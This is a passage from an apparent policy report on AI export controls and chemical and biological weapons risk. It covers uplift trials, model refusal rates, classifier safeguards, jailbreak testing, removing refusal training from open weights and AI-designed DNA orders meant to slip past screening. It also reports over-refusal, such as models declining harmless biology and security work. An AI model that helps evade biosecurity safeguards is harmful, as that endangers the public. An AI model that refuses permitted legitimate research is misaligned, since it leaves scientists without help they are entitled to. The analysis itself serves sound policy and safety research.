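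The models were from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial, so newer AI cannot explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in physical work. Zhang's result also depends on few people, since ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tests and the other 47 usually did one programming task each.

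One of the written tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop to measure practical troubleshooting. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models have since scored 55% to 61%, and that novices using older models scored 28%.

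The experts could have scored low even if they were right about most of the virology, because each question lists four to ten statements and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time would get about 26% of such questions right. The experts also had to work without colleagues, which is unusual in a laboratory.

Scores from different reports may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows practical knowledge of virology, not the ability to make a weapon.

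Novices using AI scored low, and the models usually did better alone, which suggests that the novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This limits how much AI helps novices now, but people may get better at using it, and future models may need less guidance.

Newer tests are closer to laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although their responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they had the necessary knowledge. Because these were current models, their poor choices are some evidence that newer AI has not yet solved the problems novices had in 2025.

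*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials with human participants. Those trials and two early 2024 studies by OpenAI and RAND show how much the results depend on the task.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
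| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Pilot study, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work | Trend in favor of AI, but too few people to be sure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
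| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written plans for a biological threat | Small gains, not statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams of varying expertise | Written plans for a biological attack | No significant difference |

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, because any leading model of 2026 is far more capable.

### Can hands-on skill keep novices out?

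Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the fullest case for doubting that AI makes amateurs dangerous. Instructions for most techniques have been public for decades, yet biologists still learn by working beside someone experienced. Even moving tiny amounts of liquid accurately takes practice. If the hard part is physical skill, better instructions from AI add little.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the tacit knowledge argument groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills. Thousands of high school and university students learn such skills every year.

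Active Site's trial partly supports both sides. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, which fits Jia's argument. But very few completed the whole sequence, even with eight weeks of practice in a well-equipped laboratory.

Olvera also points out that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in a row. Seven steps with a 50% chance each have a combined chance of less than 1%. Help with a single step cannot change this much, since making one of the seven certain would only double the chance to about 1.6%. But a model that helps with every step could have a large effect:

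0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%, while 0.7^7 ≈ 8%

Raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70% is a 1.4-fold improvement, the same as Active Site's uncertain estimate for a typical task. These chances are invented, and a skilled person would do better at every step. The example shows that modest uplift could matter if it extended to the whole project, though more than nine in ten attempts would still fail.

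Motive also limits the danger. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies long-term risks, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI could supply that expertise. Because the number of people who would try is so uncertain, even a precise measure of uplift would not establish how likely an attack is.

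### Chemical weapons are a different problem

The harm from a nerve agent depends on how much of it the attacker makes and how well they release it, because it does not reproduce. Killing large numbers of people therefore requires a lot of dangerous material. A contagious pathogen can spread from a few cases, so the worst biological attack could be far worse than the worst chemical one. Toxins such as ricin fall in between, since living things produce them but victims do not pass them on.

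The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both chemical and biological weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. The cult had trained scientists, a great deal of money and its own chemical plant, but it killed far fewer people than it intended.

For known chemical agents, written knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle than getting the ingredients, surviving production and spreading the product. AI advice could help someone avoid mistakes, but it could not supply a controlled chemical. In biology, someone can grow a large quantity from a small sample, so skill and troubleshooting matter more relative to the supply of materials, and AI advice could help more.

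There is much less evidence about chemical uplift. No one appears to have published a chemical counterpart to Active Site's trial, and such a trial would be dangerous to run even with milder substances. The Mythos Preview card discusses chemical risk separately, but both of its uplift trials concerned biology. Since CB-1 covers both kinds of weapon, an export official cannot tell from the label alone which kind a model could help with.

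*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the best-known chemical experiment, in which a small American drug company repurposed design software it normally used to avoid toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria for predicted toxicity. They included the nerve agent VX and other known weapons, as well as molecules the researchers had never seen.

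The researchers made none of the molecules and did not establish whether the new ones were as toxic as predicted, stable enough to use or possible to make. An attacker would also have little need for a new molecule, since known agents are already deadly. A new one might be more useful to a state trying to avoid detection or get around controls that list substances by name.

### Which laws apply

The US government controls help with chemical and biological weapons mainly through rules on what the customer intends to do. Section 744.4 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence to export anything covered by the regulations if the exporter knows it will be used to design, develop, produce, stockpile or use such weapons. The requirement applies to every country and includes ordinary goods that aren't on any control list.

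Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an exporter cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. The rule covers model weights sent privately to a foreign customer, even though they no longer have an entry on the control list. It does not normally cover weights published for anyone to download, because published software is generally outside the regulations.

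Section 744.6 prohibits American people and companies from performing, without a licence, any contract or service that they know may assist a chemical or biological weapons program. The rule applies to an American supplier that knowingly helps such a program through a hosted model, even if foreign use of the model is not an export. Separate criminal laws ban making these weapons and knowingly helping others make them.

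The control lists instead name the materials and equipment that a weapons maker might need. They draw on the work of the Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments. It formed in 1985 after Iraq had used chemical weapons made with ingredients bought from Western companies. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins, production equipment and related technology. Each government then writes its own rules and decides on its own licences. China and Russia are not members.

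These lists work best when a weapon depends on something physical that a few suppliers sell, and less well for AI. A new toxic molecule may not be on any list, although the end-use rule still covers goods that an exporter knows are for making it. The lists cover some software, including programs for controlled DNA synthesizers that can design and build working genetic elements, but not a general chatbot, even one that could advise a user on designing and building the same elements.

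In January 2025, BIS also restricted exports of certain advanced laboratory instruments, partly because they produce data that could train biological design tools. Stopping such data from spreading is hard, because the scientists who produce it often publish it.

The broadest rules are in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which prohibit these weapons regardless of what technology helped to make them. Both treaties define the prohibited weapons largely by purpose, so a pathogen or molecule designed by AI is not exempt just because it is new. They also require governments to apply the prohibitions to people and companies under their control.

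An international body inspects declared sites under the chemical weapons treaty, but the biological weapons treaty has no equivalent. Neither treaty requires AI developers to test their models. Inspectors at a chemical plant would also have no particular reason to find out which chatbot its engineers used.

### A foreign laboratory subscribes to an American model

Suppose a vaccine laboratory in Thailand subscribes to Claude Fable 5.2. Thailand is one of the five countries where advanced chips now require a licence, but the laboratory imports none. It uses far too little computing power for the remote-access rule to apply, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

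| Event | What the law requires of the supplier | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory opens an account | No dealings with people or organizations barred by sanctions | Whether the supplier should check the staff, the funding or the laboratory's safety |
| A scientist asks about published vaccine research | No export licence, because published information is outside the controls | Whether many harmless answers could together give significant help |
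| A scientist asks for unpublished know-how for producing a listed pathogen | A licence, if the answer counts as controlled technology | How to classify new text that a model wrote partly from published sources |
| The supplier learns that the work is for a weapon | No further help without a licence | How much evidence amounts to knowledge |
| The laboratory orders a listed pathogen from an American company | A licence for the shipment | Whether the seller should know what the laboratory asked the model |

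The hardest question is what the supplier knows. If an employee reads a conversation about making a weapon, it is fairly clear that the supplier knows about it. If software flags one message among millions and nobody looks at it, a court might have to decide whether the supplier ignored a warning. The export rules do not require suppliers to read every conversation, so a supplier that monitors its users carefully may take on legal responsibilities that a careless competitor avoids. A supplier that deliberately stopped monitoring to avoid those responsibilities would have a poor defense.

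Anthropic goes further than the export rules require. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If Fable refused to give the Thai laboratory help it needed, the laboratory could apply for Mythos and have Anthropic review its work. This review is company policy, so another American supplier could offer a capable model without one and still comply with export law, as long as it did not know of a prohibited use.

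Controls on materials still apply if the supplier misses something. The laboratory would need a licence or an applicable exception to get a listed pathogen or large production equipment from the United States. The American government has also tightened the rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed by Homeland Security News Wire. These measures apply at the physical stage where the 2025 trial found novices weakest. They offer much less protection against a state that can make its own materials, and such a state could also use a Chinese model.

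## Which safeguards survive an export

Anthropic can refuse the Thai laboratory's questions because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. If the laboratory ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would decide what the model should refuse. Most safeguards against chemical and biological misuse therefore depend on who runs the model.

### Who could notice an attempt

An American company that sells chips abroad will not see whether someone runs an AI model on them to get help with a nerve agent or a pathogen. Staff at the data center or the host country's police could step in, but only if something made them suspicious.

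A company that rents out computing power looks mainly for Chinese ownership and heavy use, as the November rule requires, so it could easily miss someone planning a poisoning. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the larger version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. One H100 has that much memory and falls far below the rule's threshold. The company could close the account after a tip from the police, but the customer could take the model elsewhere.

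The supplier of a hosted model can do much more, but it may not know who is using it. If a foreign ministry offers the model to the public through its own app, the supplier could refuse a dangerous request but could not bar the person who sent it unless the ministry labeled each message by user.

A hospital that holds a model's weights and runs the model for its staff can keep records and add filters, which may catch a rogue employee, but nobody monitors an attacker who has a private copy.

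| Form of access | Who could notice misuse | Who could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer or data center staff | The buyer or the host government | The American seller sees nothing after delivery |
| Rented computing power | The operator, from the account and the amount of use | The operator, by closing the account | A small dangerous job looks like any other small job |
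| Hosted model | The supplier, from the questions and answers | The supplier, by blocking answers or closing the account | Users can disguise requests or reach the model through another organization |
| Weights held by the customer | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | That may be the attacker |

### Filters on questions and answers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so its effects go abroad with them, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those effects with further training. Developers of hosted models often add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without these classifiers.

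Refusal training can also make a model less useful. Reflection, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one stage of safety training increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but reduced answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage partly reversed both changes, leaving Beam refusing about 4% more harmful requests and answering about 2% fewer harmless ones than before either stage.

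Anthropic has published detailed results for its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system checks conversations in two steps. The first classifier screens everything using signals from inside the model as it writes, which takes very little compute. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second check that takes more compute. The second check reads the answer together with the question, because an answer can look innocent on its own, and decides whether to block it.

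In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of it, or about one exchange in 2,000. The previous version had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. The new system costs one-fortieth as much as an intermediate design, which was about 50% more expensive than its predecessor. If the 23% figure applies to that predecessor, the new filters add only about 1%:

23% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a single method that would get the system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody found one. This was a high bar, since a real attacker might need only one or two answers. Experts working outside the main test did find such methods against a slightly earlier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The 0.05% figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous exchanges the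 filters miss.

Biologists run into filters far more often than other users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% and let more people ask Fable about symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

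Strict filters can drive legitimate users to Chinese models. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when American or other commercial models it accessed online refused to analyze the attacker's commands. Commey recounts that the company finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. This case concerned hacking, but a foreign vaccine laboratory whose questions keep getting blocked could also switch to a Chinese model.

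### Account monitoring and trusted access

A filter checks one conversation at a time, whereas account monitoring checks for patterns across many, such as a user splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions asked over several weeks. The supplier can then investigate, close the account or alert the authorities. But it may discover the misuse only after some of the harm is done, as in the espionage campaign of 2025.

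Monitoring works best if the supplier keeps records of conversations, but many foreign buyers dislike this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention, price and safeguards among the subjects of customer feedback. If a ministry forbids its supplier to store conversations, it protects its citizens' privacy, but the supplier loses much of its ability to detect slow, careful misuse.

Trusted access is meant to help legitimate biologists without loosening the filters for everyone. The supplier checks who a researcher is and where they work, then gives them access to a less restricted model. Anthropic does this for Mythos, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to versions of Opus and Sonnet that answer more biology questions.

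*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, most of them at SecureBio) proposes three levels of access: models would refuse the most dangerous requests from almost everyone, answer questions about risky but legitimate research only for verified scientists, and answer ordinary biology questions for anyone. The paper acknowledges that users could share their credentials and that a person's identity does not reveal their intentions. Exports make both problems harder because an American supplier may know little about a foreign institute, and a state weapons program could give its scientists genuine university posts.

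There is much less evidence about monitoring and access checks than about filters. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work, and that current evaluations mostly examine the model itself. It recommends a separate report for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A good result on the developer's own website may therefore not apply to a version that a foreign cloud company offers.

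All of these protections depend on the supplier staying in control. A contract can make them useless if it lets the customer run the model without the supplier or stops the supplier from seeing users' messages.

### Training data and DNA orders

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this "capability limitation". It survives the export of weights better than refusal training does, because a model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge. But someone who has the omitted material could still train the model on it or include it in a prompt. Leaving out too much would also make the model worse at vaccine research.

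Not every American developer does this thoroughly. For Beam, Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but it postponed filtering for particular kinds of harm until future models. The Forum, an industry group, declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards based on effectiveness, because researchers are still working out how to measure safeguards' resistance to new attacks.

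Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse to fill an order. This safeguard does not depend on the AI supplier, so it works whether the customer used Claude, DeepSeek or a textbook. It protects least in countries that do not require it, and it does not protect against chemical weapons. The equivalent safeguard there is for chemical companies to check who buys controlled ingredients.

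AI could weaken this protection too. Reflection tested whether open-weight models could design DNA orders that screening software would miss. The best, Moonshot's Kimi K3, averaged 46% of the available marks, and Beam averaged 28%. The test had only ten tasks, AI models graded the answers, and nobody ordered any DNA, so it does not measure how often commercial screening would fail. The results still suggest that governments should keep testing screening systems against new models.

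### How American and Chinese models compare

SecureBio ran the broadest comparison, in which Marshall and colleagues put each of 542 questions to 52 models ten times. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when they come from the general public and answer the other 144.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Share of risky questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | Closed | 96% |
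| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | Closed | 95% |
| Grok 4.20 | United States | Closed | 80% in the first run, 68% in July |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | Closed | 67% in May, 52% in July |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | Closed | 46% in the first run, 74% in July |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | Open | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | Closed | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 33% |
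| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 6% |

The best American hosted models refused far more risky questions than any Chinese model, but American models varied widely. Even among Anthropic's models, Haiku, a cheaper one, refused less than half as many risky questions as Opus. Caution also led Sonnet 4.6 to refuse harmless questions. It answered only 76% of them, while most models answered more than 98%, and its mistaken refusals were mostly on topics close to the dangerous ones.

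Some models' safeguards changed within weeks. Google added filters outside Gemini 3.1 Pro that made it much stricter, with little effect on harmless questions. GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive over the same period. If the Commerce Department had tested these models before approving an export package, some of its results would soon have been out of date.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that this leading Chinese model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American models tested. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, whereas the American models were hosted with their developers' filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker can easily get, but it is a poor measure of how well each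 company trained its model to refuse. It also does not measure any filters that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, uses on its own service.

Comparing open-weight models with each other is fairer. Reflection gave SecureBio's questions to five American and eight Chinese open-weight models. The three that did best were American. Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the risky questions, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. None of the others, including the American models Inkling 1T and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, refused more than 36%, so a buyer cannot assume that an American open-weight model is cautious. Reflection has an interest in the result, and its scores are not comparable with SecureBio's, where gpt-oss-120b scored 47%.

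The 13 models differed much less in knowledge. On a test of practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all scored between 48% and 61%, above SecureBio's 31% benchmark for experts. Beam scored highest, but the next four models were within one percentage point of it. So American developers are also publishing models with this knowledge.

Evidence on chemical safeguards is far weaker. Reflection asked the 13 models 408 multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. They scored from 59% to 78%, with GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 at the top and Beam at 62%. The test measured knowledge, so it doesn't show which models would refuse to help. SecureBio's questions are about biology, apart from some about toxins, and CAISI's results on sensitive scientific questions are also about biology. Neither supports the claim that American models are safer for chemistry.

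SecureBio's test also has limits within biology. It consists of single questions in English, with no attempts to trick the model, and inaccurate answers still count as answers. The scores therefore measure how readily a model responds, which is only part of how dangerous it is. Government testing could fill some of these gaps, but a former State Department official writes in Just Security that US tests of Chinese models have been slow and sporadic. The official says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stalled inside the government.

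### Does an American model replace a more dangerous one?

These comparisons seem to support exports on safety grounds. If a foreign government would otherwise run a Chinese open-weight model, selling it access to a hosted American model should lower the risk of misuse, because the American supplier can refuse requests and watch for suspicious users.

The argument fails for a determined attacker. If Malaysia bought Claude for its whole civil service, DeepSeek and Kimi would still be online, and someone in Kuala Lumpur or Ohio who wanted help with a pathogen could download either one.

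The attacker would not need to try many models, either. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of SecureBio's 398 risky questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Some of those answers may have been wrong, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is no longer a leading model. But SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by only about four months, and concludes that even the best safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

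The sale could even slightly increase the risk from this attacker. They would still have the open model and might also gain access to a stronger American one, whose filters could miss a disguised request.

The argument is more plausible for people who use whatever chatbot their employer or phone provides. An angry employee might ask an impulsive question, get a refusal and give up. A careless scientist might learn that a project needs more oversight. The supplier might also notice a user who keeps trying. A hosted American model could reduce the risk from such people if it replaced a permissive Chinese one.

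How much it could reduce that risk is unclear. People who give up after one refusal are probably among the least likely to build a working weapon. In a small trial that Reflection commissioned, 20 people without a scientific education spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten who used an early version of Beam. The Kimi group had a higher average, but one person earned about 85% of that group's points. The trial was too small to establish which model is safer, but it suggests that switching most novices from one to the other would have changed little.

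The benefit also depends on which American model the buyer chooses. By SecureBio's figures, replacing GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 would raise the share of refused questions from 33% to 95%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 would raise it only to 41%. A government with little money might well choose Haiku because it is cheaper, or use Opus for officials and a cheaper model for the public.

American weights would be an even weaker substitute. If a university replaced Kimi with Muse Glimmer, its students would probably get more refusals, but anyone with their own copy of the model could remove those refusals. Selling American chips would not improve safeguards if the buyer used them to run Kimi.

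### Who does withholding a model delay?

If attackers can find substitutes, withholding an American model may mainly inconvenience other people. Commey turns this concern into a mathematical model. A developer has an AI system that can both help and harm, and chooses one of four policies:

- keep the system hosted or otherwise under control;
- give selected defenders an early copy, then publish the weights;
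- publish the weights immediately with safeguards;
- publish them immediately with few restrictions.

The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries can steal a model, copy its abilities or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunists mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders include the many organizations that could use AI to protect people but may lack the money or contacts to get it.

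Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each find a good enough substitute at a constant average rate, written λ (lambda). A group's chance of having one after *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Publishing the weights immediately raises that chance to 100%. The smaller a group's chance of finding a substitute, the more it gains from publication. The table is based on Commey's baseline rates, a one-year period, and the assumption that the system is equally useful to everyone who gets it.

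| Group | λ per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Almost 100 percentage points |

If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model faster than defenders do, withholding it delays defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop, which gives those adversaries an advantage in access. If an adversary already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not reduce that adversary's capability at all.

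The last row of the table shows that opportunists gain most, and even a few of them could do serious harm, so publication is not necessarily better. Commey therefore also counts the everyday benefits of access, the harm from opportunists, the protection that defenders provide, the effect of safeguards on both groups, and the drawback of being unable to recall a published model. Commey gives future benefits and harms less weight than present ones.

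With the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years and then publish. Publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, followed by keeping the system under control and then by publishing with few restrictions. These rankings are sensitive to the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations, and control was best in 18% of them. That share was 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they don't measure how likely a policy is to be right.

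The model makes several simplifying assumptions. In the model, groups find substitutes independently, so one leak cannot help everyone at once, and a substitute is either good enough or useless. In the baseline, published weights are also usable immediately, although Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Commey tests some delays separately and calls the values illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them.

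The evidence Commey discusses comes mainly from cybersecurity, and the conclusions may not carry over to biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can sometimes fix it within days, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. So defenders would get less protection from a published biology model in the short term, and a mistake could kill more people. Both differences strengthen the case for keeping the most capable biology models under control.

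Exporting hosted models could give defenders access sooner without publishing the weights. If Anthropic gave verified vaccine laboratories in Thailand or Brazil access to Mythos, the laboratories would not have to wait for a Chinese equivalent, and opportunists would not automatically get a copy. In Commey's terms, this would extend controlled access to more defenders. The benefit would depend on how quickly Anthropic could verify the laboratories and whether the laboratories trusted Anthropic and Washington not to cut them off.

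## How the two aims are weighed against each other

In *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three strategies for Washington. Under control, the United States would keep advanced chips, large data centers and model weights within a small club of allies. Under diffusion, it would spread American AI as quickly as possible, before foreign markets settled on alternatives. Under leverage, it would sell to countries outside the club in return for concessions. Winter-Levy called these groupings crude, since someone can support controls on chips but oppose them on software.

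The strategies rest on different forecasts. Supporters of control often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, in which case delaying a rival by even a few months could matter a lot. Supporters of diffusion are more likely to compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change economies and armies, and they think a country gains most by using the technology widely. Models have improved very quickly since 2024, which favors the control supporters' forecast about capabilities but is weaker evidence of how fast governments and companies will put those capabilities to use.

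### Selling widely

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, is the best-known advocate of selling widely. When critics worried in May 2025 that chips sold to the Gulf would reach China, Sacks replied that security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could address this, an expert told The Cipher Brief. Woodhouse, a critic, writes in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* that Sacks would also let Nvidia sell Chinese companies everything but its latest generation of chips. Woodhouse finds this hard to reconcile with Sacks's warnings about losing the AI race to China. The two positions are compatible only if selling older chips hurts Huawei more than it helps Chinese AI developers.

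Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial case for exports to House committees on 1 December 2026, in a statement reproduced in Free Press Journal's *Read Jensen Huang's Full Opening Statement To Congress*. Huang argued that if other countries build on American infrastructure, American models will reach more users and Washington will have more say over who gets the most advanced technology. He also argued that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow.

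The point about Huawei is weaker than it sounds, because a shortage of memory already keeps Huawei from meeting demand in China. Lifting American restrictions would also not necessarily open the Chinese market, because Beijing protects it. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, write that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but that their government would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

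Nvidia has recently moved closer to its critics' position. On 30 November it said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It also backed a law to give the new remote-access rule a firmer legal basis, and said it would require foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying where chips are. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* calls this a major shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light regulation. Pressure may have contributed to the shift, since Nvidia announced it the day before Huang faced lawmakers' questions about smuggling. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of what Nvidia makes in a year.

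### Keeping a lead

Congressional critics object most strongly to chips that end up serving China. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the Senate hearing on 3 December, where the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. A House bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips going to adversaries, and would ban selling them any chip more powerful than an H200.

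In 2024 the strategy of control would have shut out India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE. Scott said he wanted American companies to lead the world, and his narrower objection was to Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The dispute in Congress over contested markets is therefore now mostly about who uses the chips.

Anthropic wants stricter limits on chip exports than Nvidia does. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for blocking shipments of these chips and tools to China and cutting off Chinese remote access to data centers in a proposal of 30 November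 2026.

Amodei's reason is that a longer lead would let American companies develop AI more carefully. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right, one such wait would use up between a fifth and a half of the lead. But a lead makes AI safer only if companies use the time for safety. There is some evidence that they might, since Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

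Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to more countries, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need the chips it wants kept from them. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims, but they do not make either case wrong.

### Selling under conditions

Many researchers support selling to contested markets if the buyer accepts safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better than the Diffusion Rule did. It also recommended cracking down on smuggling and using chips to strike deals with undecided countries. Some supporters of such deals would ask only for concessions related to AI, such as protecting model weights, reporting AI incidents and keeping registries that track chips. Others would also ask buyers to drop Huawei, end joint military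 exercises with China or support the United States in UN votes. Buyers are more likely to refuse a longer list of demands, and a concession on UN votes would not prevent diversion.

Researchers at CSET warn that without effective oversight the Gulf deals could spread American AI "in name only", because a data center full of Nvidia chips would count as an American success even if its owner's policies conflicted with American interests. Even groups close to the administration accept the need for safeguards. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports exporting AI widely under "rigorous and consistent security rules".

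Microsoft accepted conditions in the UAE, but it complained repeatedly in 2024 about how long the licences took, even after G42 had reportedly cut its ties to China. A company that agrees to every safeguard can still lose business if officials take a year to approve its licences.

### What buyers want

Buyer governments want American AI without depending on Washington. Malaysia worries about American courts' access to its data, and the French president has complained about models that someone could switch off overnight. Buyers also compare themselves with one another. An industry source told Winter-Levy that limits on each country's chips could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts that country.

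The White House has tried to answer these worries. In an interview in early 2026, Michael Kratsios offered developing countries "real AI sovereignty", which he described as infrastructure, data, models and policies under national control (Ratna, in *Trump's science and tech man lays out White House's global AI strategy*). He advised them to seek autonomy without trying to make everything themselves. The offer is attractive, but Washington cannot promise full national control while keeping the power to inspect the data center and cut off its customers.

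### A decision rule

A simple rule can show what these positions have in common and where they part. It is only an illustration, and no agency is known to use it. A sale is worth making if:

*p × D + G > H + M*

Here *p* is the probability that the sale displaces a Chinese one, *D* is the value of displacing it, and *G* is all other gains, such as profits and jobs. *H* is the expected harm from diversion, including remote use by Chinese companies. *M* is the expected change in harm from misuse.

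Suppose an American company wants to sell 5,000 chips and a hosted model to a state telecom company in Southeast Asia. Displacing Huawei would be worth $100 million to the United States, and other gains come to $15 million. There is a 10% chance that the chips end up serving China, which would do $300 million of harm, so *H* is $30 million. *M* is $5 million. All these numbers are invented.

| In millions of dollars | Displacement 60% likely | Displacement 10% likely |
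|---|---|---|
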